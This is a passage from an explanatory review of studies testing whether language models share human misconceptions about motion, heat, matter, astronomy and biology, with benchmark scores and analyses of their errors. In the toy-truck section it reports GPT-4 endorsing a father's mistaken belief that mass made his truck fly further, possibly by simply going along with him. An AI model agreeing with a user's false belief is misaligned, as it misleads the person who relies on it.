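Tufino and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 all the questions again, with its reasoning set to medium and to high. The table shows its share of correct answers on the six questions where it had done worst.

| Question | Main type of error with reasoning off | Off | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling pendulum | Reasoning | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Orbital motion | Reasoning | 43% | 97% | 93% |
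| Water on a slope without friction | Visual | 7% | 60% | 90% |
| Question 20 | Visual | 10% | 63% | 50% |
| Water on a slope with friction | Visual | 3% | 23% | 13% |
| Drone and boat | Visual | 0% | 7% | 13% |

The reasoning errors that had been the main problem on the pendulum question, the orbit question and the reworded question about the attached frame almost disappeared when reasoning was turned on. GPT-5.2 gave 35 wrong answers in 90 attempts at these three questions with reasoning off, two with reasoning on medium and four on high. Halloun and Hestenes's students defended their beliefs even against demonstrations, which suggests that a person with a firm misconception about pendulums would probably not lose it by thinking for longer. GPT-5.2 evidently had the correct physics available and did not always use it.

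Models barely improved on the drone question. Once a model has misread the drone's path as diagonal, more reasoning from that description only confirms the wrong answer. Tufino and colleagues conclude that reasoning removes errors of logic but cannot make up for misreading the picture.

The question about water on a frictionless slope is an exception to this rule. The researchers coded its errors as mainly visual, yet the score rose from 7% to 90%. One possible reason is that the coding was less clear-cut here. The chatbots often described the water too vaguely to judge, so the coders used the physics part of the response to decide whether the model had read the picture correctly. Some errors coded as visual may therefore have begun as mistakes about where the surface should lie. The published coding covers only the runs with reasoning off, so it cannot show whether this explanation is right.

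The researchers also suggest that too much reasoning can hurt performance, because scores on three of the questions in the table were highest at medium reasoning effort. The evidence for this is thin, since the drops beyond medium are small enough that they could easily be chance. The score on question 20 fell from 63% to 50%, a difference of four runs out of 30. The difference was three runs on the question about water with friction and one run on the orbit question.

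Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and Tufino and colleagues reran the test on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a higher temperature and with medium reasoning. The new model got question 20 right in every run, up from 13% of runs for the old model. It got the drone question right in 17% of runs, down from 40%.

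## How do models handle everyday physical situations?

The questions on the FCI and the CRCI describe simple scenes, but their wording contains clues to the solution. A reader who sees "frictionless surface" knows that this is a mechanics problem and can often guess which law applies. People who ask about something they saw at home don't use such phrases. They include irrelevant details, leave out important ones, and often add a guess of their own. A model that had learned to connect textbook phrases with textbook solutions could do well on a concept inventory and still fail on these everyday questions.

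### The toy truck

In 2023, West described an everyday situation to GPT-4, which had just answered 28 of the 30 FCI questions correctly. He wrote as a father who had been racing toy vehicles off the dining table with his toddler. The big truck he pushed had gone much further before landing than the little sedan his son pushed, and he asked whether this was because the truck was so much bulkier. GPT-4 agreed that it might be. It wrote that the truck's greater mass gave it more momentum, which would make it travel further.

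A toy's mass has almost no effect on where it lands once it has left the table. As with the ball that the walking woman drops, only the height of the fall and the forward speed matter. From a table 75 centimetres high, a toy that leaves at 2 metres per second lands about 78 centimetres away, and one that leaves at 1 metre per second lands about 39 centimetres away. The father probably just gave his truck more speed than the toddler gave the sedan.

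GPT-4 assumed that both toys received roughly the same force, but that assumption supports the opposite conclusion. If the force acts over the same distance, a truck with four times the sedan's mass does leave with twice the momentum, but at half the speed, so it lands half as far away.

GPT-4 treated momentum as something a moving object carries that takes it further, which is close to how people with the impetus belief talk about force. But the father had already suggested this explanation, and GPT-4 may just have gone along with him. West also considers his question harder than the FCI question that inspired it, because it requires reasoning backwards from the distances to a difference in speed. The question was one of three brief, informal tests, which are too few to show how common such errors were. He reports that GPT-4 failed badly in these tests, but that other people had got more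 reasonable answers with different wording.

### Stories with a hidden inference

In *INTUIT*, Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues used a much larger set of everyday questions. They wrote 24 story templates, and a program filled in different names, objects and details to produce 5,760 versions, so a model is unlikely to have seen any particular one before. Each story ends with a question and four possible answers. In one, somebody either drops a glass ornament or puts it down gently, and the reader has to predict what happens to it. The rest of the story and the answer options stay the same, so a model has to use that difference to work out what happens. Other stories depend on what a character believes, intends or feels.

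The researchers tested 147 people and four OpenAI models that have since been superseded: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini, a small reasoning model. On stories that required one inference, people got about 86% of the control versions right. Across all versions of these stories, GPT-4o scored about 3 percentage points lower than people, and the smaller models scored roughly 10 to 15 points lower.

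The models' weaknesses were not specific to physical inferences. Prunty and colleagues divided physical inferences into those about what an object is made of, what it does and where it is, and social inferences into those about beliefs, intentions and feelings. The table shows, in percentage points, how a model's accuracy changed relative to people's when a story required each type of inference.

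| Model | What an object does | What a character intends | What a character feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −13 | −10 | +13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −19 | +7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −10 | −23 | +7 |
| o3-mini | −14 | −28 | +15 |

The −28 is presumably o3-mini's, although it appears next to GPT-4.1-mini's name in the paper. For the other three types of inference, the differences varied by model.

Some stories required two inferences at once, such as whether a dropped ornament would break and whether its owner would be upset. People's accuracy fell from about 70% in the control versions to about 52% when both inferences mattered. GPT-4o did about as well as people on these stories overall. The researchers suspect that the format lowered people's accuracy because they had to notice small differences in wording. If so, many of the human errors came from misreading and had little to do with beliefs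 about the physical world.

### Soup on the table

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether models and people get the same questions wrong. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 142 people and 46 models question by question on 433 short prompts about everyday situations. In one scenario, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The answer is colder, but people and models often chose warmer. Both did well when the soup was on the stove. The study also reversed the scenarios, giving the outcome and asking for the likely cause.

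Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters, matched people's results most closely. The table compares Gemma with people on eight of the 11 types of question. Gemma's margin is its raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one, so a negative margin means that it scored the wrong answer higher on average.

| Type of question | People correct | Gemma's margin |
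|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | +15.7 |
| An action moves an object | 88% | +12.0 |
| An action leaves an object's state unchanged | 79% | +2.7 |
| Whether a distant place is in front, behind, left or right | 75% | +4.5 |
| An action leaves an object's position unchanged | 70% | −1.0 |
| Whether a nearby object is in front, behind, left or right | 67% | +1.3 |
| The compass direction of a distant place | 64% | −2.5 |
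| The compass direction of a nearby object | 58% | −7.3 |

Across all question types, in both the original and the reversed form, the correlation between Gemma and people was 0.89, but the match on individual questions was only moderate. Each question has just one wrong option, so a model and a person who both get it wrong must give the same answer. The results therefore show that people and models find similar questions difficult, which is weaker evidence of a shared belief than if they had chosen the same wrong answer out of three or four.

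Stronger models made fewer of these errors. People averaged 71%, Gemma 4 12B scored 61%, GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%. The stronger models' answers also matched people's less closely, because these models avoided mistakes that people often made.

Few people can believe that a stove heats soup on a table, so some participants may have assumed that the text mentioned the stove for a reason and imagined Ali cooking. This would also help explain why, in a follow-up experiment, 79% of people correctly answered that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% did so for stew. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that inattention doesn't explain the mistakes, since people who saw a question again tended to repeat their mistake and even justified it in writing. But people who had settled on a natural reading of an odd text would do the same.

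Another scenario is closer to the mechanics on the FCI. Ali is in a wagon and pushes on it, and both people and models tend to answer that the wagon moves. But a steady push doesn't move it, because his feet or seat push it backwards while his hands push it forwards. When the question instead said whether the wagon moved and left people and models to infer where Ali was, both did very well. Studdiford and Lupyan see these results as inconsistent, but someone who thinks that pushing from inside works could still place Ali behind the wagon, because people usually push from there.

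They attribute the errors to pattern matching. In their view, people and models respond to every detail in a description, including irrelevant ones, rather than first extracting its abstract structure. In one example, Ali has a city or a painting to his north and turns around. Turning around doesn't change which way north is, but people and models did worse with the painting, perhaps because it suggests a room, where people rarely think in compass directions. This resembles diSessa's account, in which particular features of a situation prompt intuitions. It would also fit Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander's finding that some students drew a straight path for water leaving a curved tube but a curved path for a ball.

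To test the explanation, Studdiford and Lupyan examined the open models' attention heads, the components that pass information between words. For each problem, they wrote three variants that changed a relevant detail, such as north to south, and three that changed an irrelevant one, such as a painting to a mountain. They then copied a head's activity from a variant into the model's run on the original problem and measured how much the answer shifted. This showed whether the head responded more to the problem's structure or to its content.

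Switching off the attention heads most sensitive to content quickly weakened the models' resemblance to people. Switching off those most sensitive to structure weakened it less than switching off heads at random. This pattern held across 15 models. However, removing the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than removing other heads did, so a model may have become less like people partly because it got worse at the task in general. For people, the explanation rests on the similarity of their errors to the models' errors, because researchers can't run the same experiment on human brains. Studdiford and Lupyan don't claim that people or models lack abstract knowledge, since they found heads that respond to structure. They suspect that the strongest models also match patterns, only better ones, but could not inspect those models.

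### Can models recognise an impossible event?

Other researchers show a model a video and ask whether the events in it could happen. The method comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at something that violates their expectations, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. *GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2023) contains 16 such tests, which use simulated videos and cover eight basic expectations, including that unsupported objects fall, solid objects do not pass through each other and hidden objects continue to exist. Half of the videos show something impossible, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50%.

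People got about 80% right. The video models scored at or below chance, in some cases because the scoring program could not read their answers as yes or no. These models were small and could not reliably tell which way a ball was rolling, so they were unlikely to judge correctly whether its path was possible. When the researchers replaced the videos with written descriptions, GPT-4 scored 75%. It therefore had much of the relevant knowledge in verbal form, although reading a description that picks out the important events is easier than finding them in a video.

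By 2025, poor basic vision could no longer fully explain the failures. Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) found in *Pixels to Principles* that the largest Qwen 2.5 VL model, with 72 billion parameters, correctly answered 99.7% of simple questions about colour, shape and movement under the most favourable scoring method. But none of the models they tested exceeded 54% overall on GRASP's physics videos, although some did well on individual scenes. InternVL 2.5, for example, scored 98% on one about gravity and support.

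To find out where the information was lost, Ballout and colleagues trained small classifiers to tell possible from impossible videos using the models' internal activity. On GRASP, the image-processing part of each model contained enough information to do this, but the language model that produced the answer didn't use it effectively. The classifiers learned from labelled videos of the same kinds of scene, so they may have relied on visual differences specific to those scenes. Their success therefore doesn't establish that the image-processing part understood the physics.

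*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that uses realistic videos in which something hides part of the action or the camera turns away. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that may have a brick in the way. If the brick is there, the ball should hit it and change direction. Otherwise, it should roll straight on. Each outcome is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model has to remember whether there was a brick.

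People got 96% right on the main set of videos. The best language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 56%, even though the researchers reported each model's best result from about a dozen runs. Ballout and colleagues' classifiers also performed at chance on these videos, which suggests that here even the image-processing part had not captured the relevant information.

Both human scores come from majority votes among three viewers, which usually hide individual mistakes. If a single viewer is right with probability *p* and the viewers' errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

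3p² − 2p³

On IntPhys 2, a majority score of 96% would then correspond to about 89% for a single viewer. On GRASP, the majority score of 80% would correspond to about 71%. People had difficulty on GRASP partly because of one inertia test, in which they could not see that a ball bounced off at the wrong angle. Even by the lower estimates, people score well above the models.

In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) showed models photographs of wooden block towers and asked whether each tower was stable. People were right only 66% of the time. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did slightly better than chance, and no other model clearly beat chance.

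People make many mistakes when judging the towers, so a model could in principle share them. GPT-4V was the only model whose judgments were related to people's, but they accounted for only about 7% of the variation in people's answers, while the group's average judgment accounted for about 35%. GPT-4V's answers therefore did not reflect most of what people's judgments had in common.

These failures are different from the toy-truck answer. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, distinguish errors that arise because a model lacks an ability people have from errors that reproduce a human bias. A person might well think that a bulky toy flies further, but hardly any adult thinks that a ball can pass through a brick. People are generally good at recognising such events, and their misconceptions appear when they have to predict or explain motion explicitly,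 as when they draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. A model that accepts the ball passing through the brick is therefore not reproducing a human misconception. Like the models that misread the CRCI's drawings, it may not have detected what happened.

### Have newer models caught up?

The best models had overtaken people on written scenarios by the time of Studdiford and Lupyan's study, at least on its questions. The evidence from video is less encouraging, but it comes mostly from smaller or older models. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested four open models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, in *PhysMRV* (July 2026). When asked directly, the models scored between 48% and 50% on both GRASP and IntPhys 2. One judged most events plausible whatever the video showed.

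To help the models, Wang and colleagues then gave them a written description of each video, a list of its events, and physical rules retrieved from similar examples. The best result rose to only 58%, still far below the human scores. The models they tested were much smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026, so these results are a poor guide to what those systems can do.

Two other papers report similar difficulties. On the language-based part of *WorldBench* (2026), the highest score was 50%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. The paper describes the results as only slightly better than chance. *PhysVista* (2026) reports that models using both images and text are relatively good at perceiving a scene but worse at predicting what will happen next, working out what would have happened under different conditions, and judging how plausible an event is.

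Video models have also fallen short of people on IntPhys 2. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) applied classifiers to the internal activity of three video generators and four video encoders, and obtained accuracies of roughly 55% to 68%. These scores are not directly comparable with a chatbot's, because the systems are not language models and a classifier can extract information that a system would not use in an answer. Still, the scores suggest that training on video does not by itself produce expectations about objects as reliable as people's.

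## Do models repeat folk beliefs about heat, matter, life and the sky?

Researchers have tested models far more thoroughly on motion and force than on heat, matter, living things and the sky, although teachers have written concept inventories for those subjects too.

Many people think of heat as a substance that an object contains, as a sponge contains water. In physics, heat is energy that passes from a hotter object to a colder one because their temperatures differ. An object has a temperature and an internal energy, the total energy of its particles, but it does not contain heat.

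People commonly believe that matter disappears when water evaporates or sugar dissolves, because they can no longer see it. In fact, the molecules have only spread out through the air or the water.

In biology, people often explain a trait by its purpose. *Undergraduate Biology Students' Teleological and Essentialist Misconceptions* lists, for example, the idea that plants give off oxygen because animals need it. Natural selection works without such a goal, because individuals differ by chance and those whose differences help them survive and reproduce leave more offspring.

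The seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, which changes how high the Sun climbs and how long the days last. Many people instead believe that summer comes when the Earth is closer to the Sun, but the Earth is closest in early January, during the northern winter. At 45 degrees north, level ground receives about two and a half times as much sunlight at noon in midsummer as in midwinter, ignoring absorption by the air. The changing distance alters the amount by only about 7%. Not everyone who misunderstands the seasons blames distance. In *Indagación llevada a cabo con docentes de primaria en formación*, Gangui, Iglesias and Quinteros (2010) found that many trainee primary teachers gave no cause and instead explained the seasons by something else about the climate.

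### A heat test that asks for reasons

In November 2023, Kırbulut Güneş and Güneş gave a 20-question test to ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard (now Gemini), and reported the results in *Examining chatbot-generated responses on heat and temperature* (2026). The test covers seven misconceptions with more than one question each, including the beliefs that skin is a good thermometer, that 40°C is twice as hot as 20°C and that woollen clothes give off heat.

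Each question asks for an answer, a reason, and how sure the test-taker is of each. The chatbots always gave a rating of sure or certain, so the researchers ignored these ratings. They counted a response as a misconception only if both the answer and the reason expressed it. The table shows the results of the first test.

| Response | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and reason | 5 | 18 | 10 |
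| Misconception in both | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Misconception in the answer only | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Misconception in the reason only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any other error | 10 | 1 | 7 |

Only three of the 27 faulty responses expressed a listed misconception in both parts. Anyone who looked at the answers alone would have credited ChatGPT-3.5 with at least five misconceptions instead of two, because in three responses it gave a correct reason for a mistaken answer. (The paper's text describes these three the other way round, but its question-by-question results list them as here.)

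The strict rule can also miss misconceptions. In one question, cheese, olives, eggs and apples have been in a refrigerator for so long that they no longer exchange heat. The foods must all have the same temperature, but when asked again in follow-up interviews, ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard both answered that they had the same internal energy. Kırbulut Güneş and Güneş point out that students often confuse heat with internal energy too, but they coded the responses as a lack of knowledge because this confusion was not among the test's seven misconceptions.

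### Three versions of one problem

ChatGPT-4 got the refrigerator question right but made a similar mistake about two sandwiches, one with sausage and one with cheese. They come out of the toaster at the same temperature and give off the same amount of heat in five minutes. Their internal energies must fall by the same amount, but their temperatures need not. The fall in temperature is

ΔT = Q ÷ C

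where *Q* is the heat given off and *C* is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the sandwich by one degree. If each gives off 6,000 joules, a sandwich with a heat capacity of 600 joules per degree cools by 10 degrees, and one with a heat capacity of 400 cools by 15. ChatGPT-4 claimed that the sandwiches had the same temperature and the same internal energy. The researchers classed this as the belief that equal amounts of heat bring different substances to the same temperature.

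Two other questions pose much the same problem. In one, a box of cheese and a box of olives give off equal heat in a refrigerator, and ChatGPT-4 gave the correct answer and reason. In the other, water and milk receive equal heat from a stove, and its response was faulty but did not count as a misconception. If ChatGPT-4 held a general belief about equal heat, it should have made the same mistake on all three questions.

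ChatGPT-3.5's two misconceptions were just as isolated. In a question about adding cold lemon juice to hot soup, it treated the temperature of the mixture as the sum of the two temperatures, but the researchers did not record that misconception on the two other questions about mixing. This looks more like the unconnected human errors described earlier than like a naive theory of heat.

ChatGPT-4 had the same difficulty with the same two questions when the researchers repeated the test about a week later. This suggests the errors are consistent, but both tests took place in one continuing conversation, so ChatGPT-4 may have been able to copy its earlier answers.

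In the interviews, ChatGPT-3.5 also defined heat, temperature and internal energy well but became inconsistent again when it had to apply them. Its recall wasn't reliable either. It correctly defined temperature in the interview as a measure of the particles' average kinetic energy, but it never gave a fully correct response to the test question about that definition. All three chatbots did well on the questions about why wool and padded vests keep people warm. These questions may have required little more than recall, because popular science often explains that clothing traps air and slows the loss of heat.

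### Were the trainee teachers wrong in the same way?

Kırbulut Güneş and Güneş compared the chatbots with trainee physics teachers studied in Çelik's 2022 master's thesis. The trainees held all seven misconceptions, and the chatbots between them clearly expressed three. Both groups therefore made some of the same errors, but the paper does not give the share of trainees who held each misconception, so the comparison cannot show whether the chatbots expressed the most common ones.

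Between the two tests, the chatbots received the texts that Çelik had written to correct the trainees' misconceptions. Each text states a false belief, explains what is wrong with it and applies the correct idea to everyday cases. The texts corrected five of the seven misconceptions in the trainees. One of those five was the misconception about equal heat, which ChatGPT-4 expressed again on the second test. ChatGPT-3.5 had expressed the two misconceptions that the texts failed to correct in the trainees, but it expressed neither on the second test.

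So the chatbots' misconceptions did not change with teaching the way the trainees' had, though each misconception was tested with a single question. ChatGPT-3.5's fully correct responses also rose from five to ten. Its answers varied so much that some of this gain could have come from asking again, and the researchers did not run a comparison without the texts.

### When is "heat flows" a mistake?

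The belief that heat is a substance doesn't quite match any of the seven misconceptions on that test, but Vakarou, Stylos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Science Education*, report signs of it in ChatGPT's answers to the Thermal Concept Evaluation, a 26-question test about everyday situations. Some answers from January 2024 treated heat as a substance that flows even without a temperature difference. Others attributed the feeling of hot or cold directly to heat.

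Such answers are hard to interpret because physicists also say that heat flows, and ChatGPT-3.5's correct definition in the other study used the same verb. A model could have picked up the phrase from text that expresses the false belief or from text that explains the accepted physics. The mistake is to think that heat flows without a temperature difference, so a good test would ask about two objects of different sizes at the same temperature. Someone who thinks of heat as a substance might expect it to pass from the larger object, which has more of it, to the smaller one, but no net heat passes between them.

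ChatGPT got 14 of the 26 questions right in January and 23 in September 2024. Vakarou and colleagues found that it still confused heat with internal energy in September, much as the chatbots in the Turkish study had. Vakarou's team asked each question only once in each period and did not publish how often each misconception occurred, so it is unclear how common these errors are.

### The diluted sugar and the closed container

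The 2023 study by Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt also tested ChatGPT on the Chemical Concepts Inventory, a multiple-choice test of basic ideas in chemistry. ChatGPT averaged 55%, slightly above its 51% on the Force Concept Inventory.

| Topic in chemistry | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Phase change, such as evaporation | 5 | 78% |
| Conservation of matter | 10 | 75% |
| Amounts that react together | 4 | 59% |
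| Physical and chemical changes | 2 | 56% |
| Thermodynamics | 2 | 19% |
| Solutions | 3 | 0% |

If the score of zero on solutions covers all eight runs, as the other percentages suggest, all 24 of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. Even with five options per question, random guessing would produce that result only about 0.5% of the time. The errors were therefore systematic, but the published scores do not show which wrong options ChatGPT chose.

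One question is about how adding water to sugar water changes the number of sugar molecules in a sample. ChatGPT correctly wrote that the sugar becomes less concentrated and that the total number of sugar molecules stays the same, but it wrongly concluded that a half-litre sample would contain as many sugar molecules as before.

Suppose a litre of the solution contains 20 grams of sugar, so half a litre contains 10. Adding another litre of water spreads the 20 grams over two litres, so half a litre now contains only 5. If every half-litre still contained 10 grams, as ChatGPT's answer implies, the two litres would contain 40 grams, even though no sugar was added.

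This is the opposite of the belief that dissolved matter vanishes. ChatGPT seems to have applied a true statement about the whole solution to a sample of it. Wheeler and colleagues likewise describe the answer as accurate about concentration but wrong about the sample. A student who has memorised that dilution leaves the amount of sugar unchanged might well make the same mistake, but the study reports no student results for this question.

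The other answer sounds much more like the folk belief. When asked about water that had evaporated in a closed container, ChatGPT wrote that the area once filled with water molecules would contain no molecules. This is wrong because the molecules can't escape a closed container and spread through the whole space as vapour. Wheeler and colleagues think ChatGPT treated the container as open.

ChatGPT's explanation does not show whether that is right, because it could mean either that the water no longer existed or that it had gone somewhere else. Only the first is the folk belief. "Empty" is even nearly correct in one sense. Steam at the boiling point takes up about 1,600 times the volume of the liquid, so a view that held 20 molecules of liquid water would usually hold none after the water evaporated. But ChatGPT did not give this reason. The scores of 75% on conservation and 78% on phase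 change make a general belief in vanishing matter unlikely. Asking whether the sealed container weighs less after the water evaporates would be a more direct test.

Both answers resemble GPT-3.5's errors with the ball on a string, where it stated the right principle and then misapplied it. *Interview with the Chatbot* (2023), a commentary on how chatbots explain chemistry, likens them more closely to people, reporting "fascinating similarities" between chatbots' and learners' explanations. Chatbots and learners could still reach different wrong answers through similar explanations, as the sugar question may illustrate.

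### High scores on heat and astronomy

*Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* tested GPT-4o on inventories including several on heat and astronomy. The table shows the model's scores on English versions from 2024, beside average scores other studies reported for undergraduates after a course.

| Inventory | GPT-4o | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal Concept Evaluation | 88% | 78% |
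| Heat and Temperature Conceptual Evaluation | 76% | 78% |
| Thermodynamic Concept Survey | 79% | 43 to 58% |
| Astronomy Diagnostic Test | 78% | 41 to 54% |
| Test of Astronomy Standards | 83% | 44% |
| Lunar Phases Concept Inventory | 65% | 42 to 55% |

These scores do not show whether GPT-4o's errors were humanlike. The two general astronomy tests include questions on the seasons, but a score of 78% or 83% does not show whether GPT-4o ever chose the Earth's distance from the Sun as the cause. The researchers also note that astronomy inventories tend to ask for factual knowledge. A model could repeat that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons without being able to work out the seasons on a planet with no tilt and a very elongated orbit, where distance would cause them.

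Across all subjects and languages, when GPT-4o got a question wrong in all three attempts, it chose the same wrong option each time in 53% of cases, compared with about 6% expected from random choice among four wrong options. But the drone question on the CRCI showed that misreading a picture can also produce a very consistent error. GPT-4o scored 81% on text-only questions and 49% on those that required interpreting an image, and astronomy was among the subjects with an especially large gap.

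The lunar phases test would be a good place to look for shared beliefs. According to *Resource Letter* (2016), a guide to physics and astronomy tests, the test's developers drew its content from students' ideas and designed it for model analysis, the method Bao and Redish use to detect mixtures of ideas. *The Elements of Item Response Theory and its Framework* (2012) lists dozens of students' ideas about the Moon, including that it changes its physical shape during its phases and that it follows people's cars. Sorting GPT-4o's wrong answers on the test by the idea behind each option would show whether it had a consistent false picture of the Moon's phases or had made unrelated mistakes.

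### Does a model explain life by its purpose?

For biology, even overall scores of this kind seem scarce. *Large Language Model and Traditional Machine Learning Scoring of Evolutionary Explanations* used language models to grade explanations of evolution, but a model that recognises a purpose-based explanation in someone else's work might still produce one itself.

A test of purpose-based explanation would have the same problem as a test that uses the phrase "heat flows". Biologists also say that birds have wings for flying, as shorthand for the fact that animals whose wings worked better left more descendants. A model that agrees with the sentence may be using the shorthand or expressing the misconception.

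Questions where the two explanations predict different things would be more informative. Suppose an antibiotic kills most of the bacteria in a dish and the survivors are resistant. If bacteria became resistant because they needed to, none would have been resistant before the drug arrived, whereas if the drug selected among chance differences, some probably were. Many textbooks use this example, so a model could answer from memory. A better test would be to ask whether some members of an invented species already had a useful trait before their environment changed, so that the model has to apply natural selection without the familiar wording.

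## Do the errors change as models grow and improve?

A newer model usually scores higher than an older one. The improvement can come from more parameters, different training, or longer reasoning before the model answers, and new releases often combine all three. To measure the effect of size alone, researchers need models of different sizes with the same training. To measure the effect of reasoning, they can test one model with reasoning off and on, as Tufino and colleagues did with GPT-5.2.

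The number of errors and the kind of error can also change independently. Suppose a small model gets 50% of questions about moving objects wrong, and a fifth of those errors express the impetus belief. A larger model gets only 20% wrong, but half of its errors express the belief. The larger model has a much better score, and its errors look much more human. Yet both models express the impetus belief in 10% of their answers.

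### Larger models that repeated more falsehoods

The best-known evidence that making a model larger can make it worse comes from *TruthfulQA* (2021), by Lin, Hilton and Evans. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, in 38 categories including health, law and politics. One question is what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people.

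Within a model family, the largest models were generally the least truthful. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million. Lin and colleagues suggested that a larger model is better at predicting what people write, including the false things they often write. They also edited the questions into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on those, so they had not become worse at facts in general.

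The scoring explains part of the result. An answer counted as truthful if it made no false claim, so a small model could score well with uninformative answers, and the larger models gave more informative ones. But the larger models also did worse in a multiple-choice version, where models could not give an uninformative answer. Lin and colleagues had also dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly, which made that model look worse. This selection is a less convincing explanation for GPT-J's results, because they had not used GPT-J to choose the questions.

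Later models did not follow this pattern. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compared Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, with Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many but was trained on more than four times as much text. Without worked examples in the prompt, Chinchilla got 43.6% of the TruthfulQA questions right and Gopher 29.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions after initial training on text, but much better after further training on human feedback. How developers trained a model therefore mattered at least as much as its size.

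TruthfulQA is a poor test of folk science. Most of its questions are about topics such as superstitions, conspiracy theories and the law, and few involve force or heat. Each question stands alone, so the answers can't show whether a model's false beliefs fit together. The questions have also been public since 2021, so recent models may have been trained on them.

### Intuitive errors that came and went

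In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave OpenAI's models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and found that humanlike errors rose and then fell. In the classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

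The smallest models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor the obvious wrong one, which suggests that they had not understood the puzzles. As the models grew, they gave the obvious wrong answer more often, but the ChatGPT models mostly avoided it. The ChatGPT models often worked through the puzzle in writing first, but they remained accurate when the researchers prevented this, so written reasoning does not fully explain the improvement. ChatGPT's training also differed from that of the earlier models and may have included many similar puzzles.

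A model has to understand a question before it can make the human mistake, so misconceptions about physics might follow the same course. But these puzzles do not test physics. Someone who answers "10 cents" will usually accept the correction after checking the sum, whereas misconceptions about motion are often much harder to correct.

The closest evidence from school subjects comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that larger Qwen models agreed with students slightly more. This increase could come entirely from the larger models getting different questions wrong.

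### One model in 35 languages

*Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, the largest survey of physics concept inventories, tested only GPT-4o, so it cannot show whether errors change from one model to another. Kortemeyer and colleagues collected 14,022 of the model's answers to screenshots of 54 inventories in 35 languages. Its average score in English was 71%. It did best on heat and thermodynamics (85%) and worst on laboratory skills (35%), such as handling measurement uncertainty. Laboratory skills was the only category in which it did worse than the average undergraduate after a course.

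On the Force Concept Inventory, GPT-4o scored 74% in Portuguese, 22% in Tamil and 20% in Punjabi, the last of which is no better than guessing. A difference in physics knowledge is unlikely to explain this gap. The researchers suggest that the model may have misread non-Latin characters or had trouble combining English instructions with a question in another script. They also could not check most of the translations. A low score in one of these languages is therefore weak evidence about what the model had learned about motion.

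The same questions tended to be difficult in every language. GPT-4o answered the translated versions correctly 82% of the time when it had got the English question right in all three attempts, and 18% of the time when it had got it wrong in all three. The same misconceptions could explain the errors in each language, but so could misreading the picture, which usually stays the same when a question is translated.

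On the question about the ball on a string, for example, GPT-4o chose the right path once in 96 attempts across 32 languages and the same wrong path 88 times. It often explained the physics reasonably and then picked the wrong curve from the drawing, as GPT-4 had done in Aldazharova and colleagues' test. The error persisted from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but it was an error in reading a picture.

Pictures lowered GPT-4o's scores only when the question couldn't be answered without them. When the text already contained everything in the picture, GPT-4o scored 79%, nearly the same as on questions without pictures.

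### The Force Concept Inventory after GPT-4

Gao, Merzdorf and colleagues, in *An Assessment of ChatGPT 4o’s Performance on Mechanical Engineering Concept Inventories*, found an even sharper split on the FCI. GPT-4o answered all ten questions without pictures correctly and only ten of the 20 with pictures. The ten presumably include the tennis ball in the wind, the empty office chair and the box that a woman pushes twice as hard, which GPT-4 had answered correctly in 5, 7 and 11 of Aldazharova and colleagues' 40 runs. At those rates, a model would get all three right in a single attempt only

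5/40 × 7/40 × 11/40 ≈ 0.6%

of the time. So GPT-4o probably made fewer of these conceptual errors, including the claim that the force of the hit still acts on the tennis ball. The improvement may owe something to the format, though, since GPT-4 had answered the tennis and chair questions correctly when West typed them in.

Three studies have now tested models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 on the FCI.

| Study | Model | Questions | Attempts per question | Score |
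|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 30 | 1 | 67% |
| Reid and Galloway | GPT-4o | 30 | 10 | 69% |
| Reid and Galloway | GPT-5.2 | 30 | 10 | 86% |
| Deutsch and Oca | GPT-5.1 | 20 | 100 | 76% |

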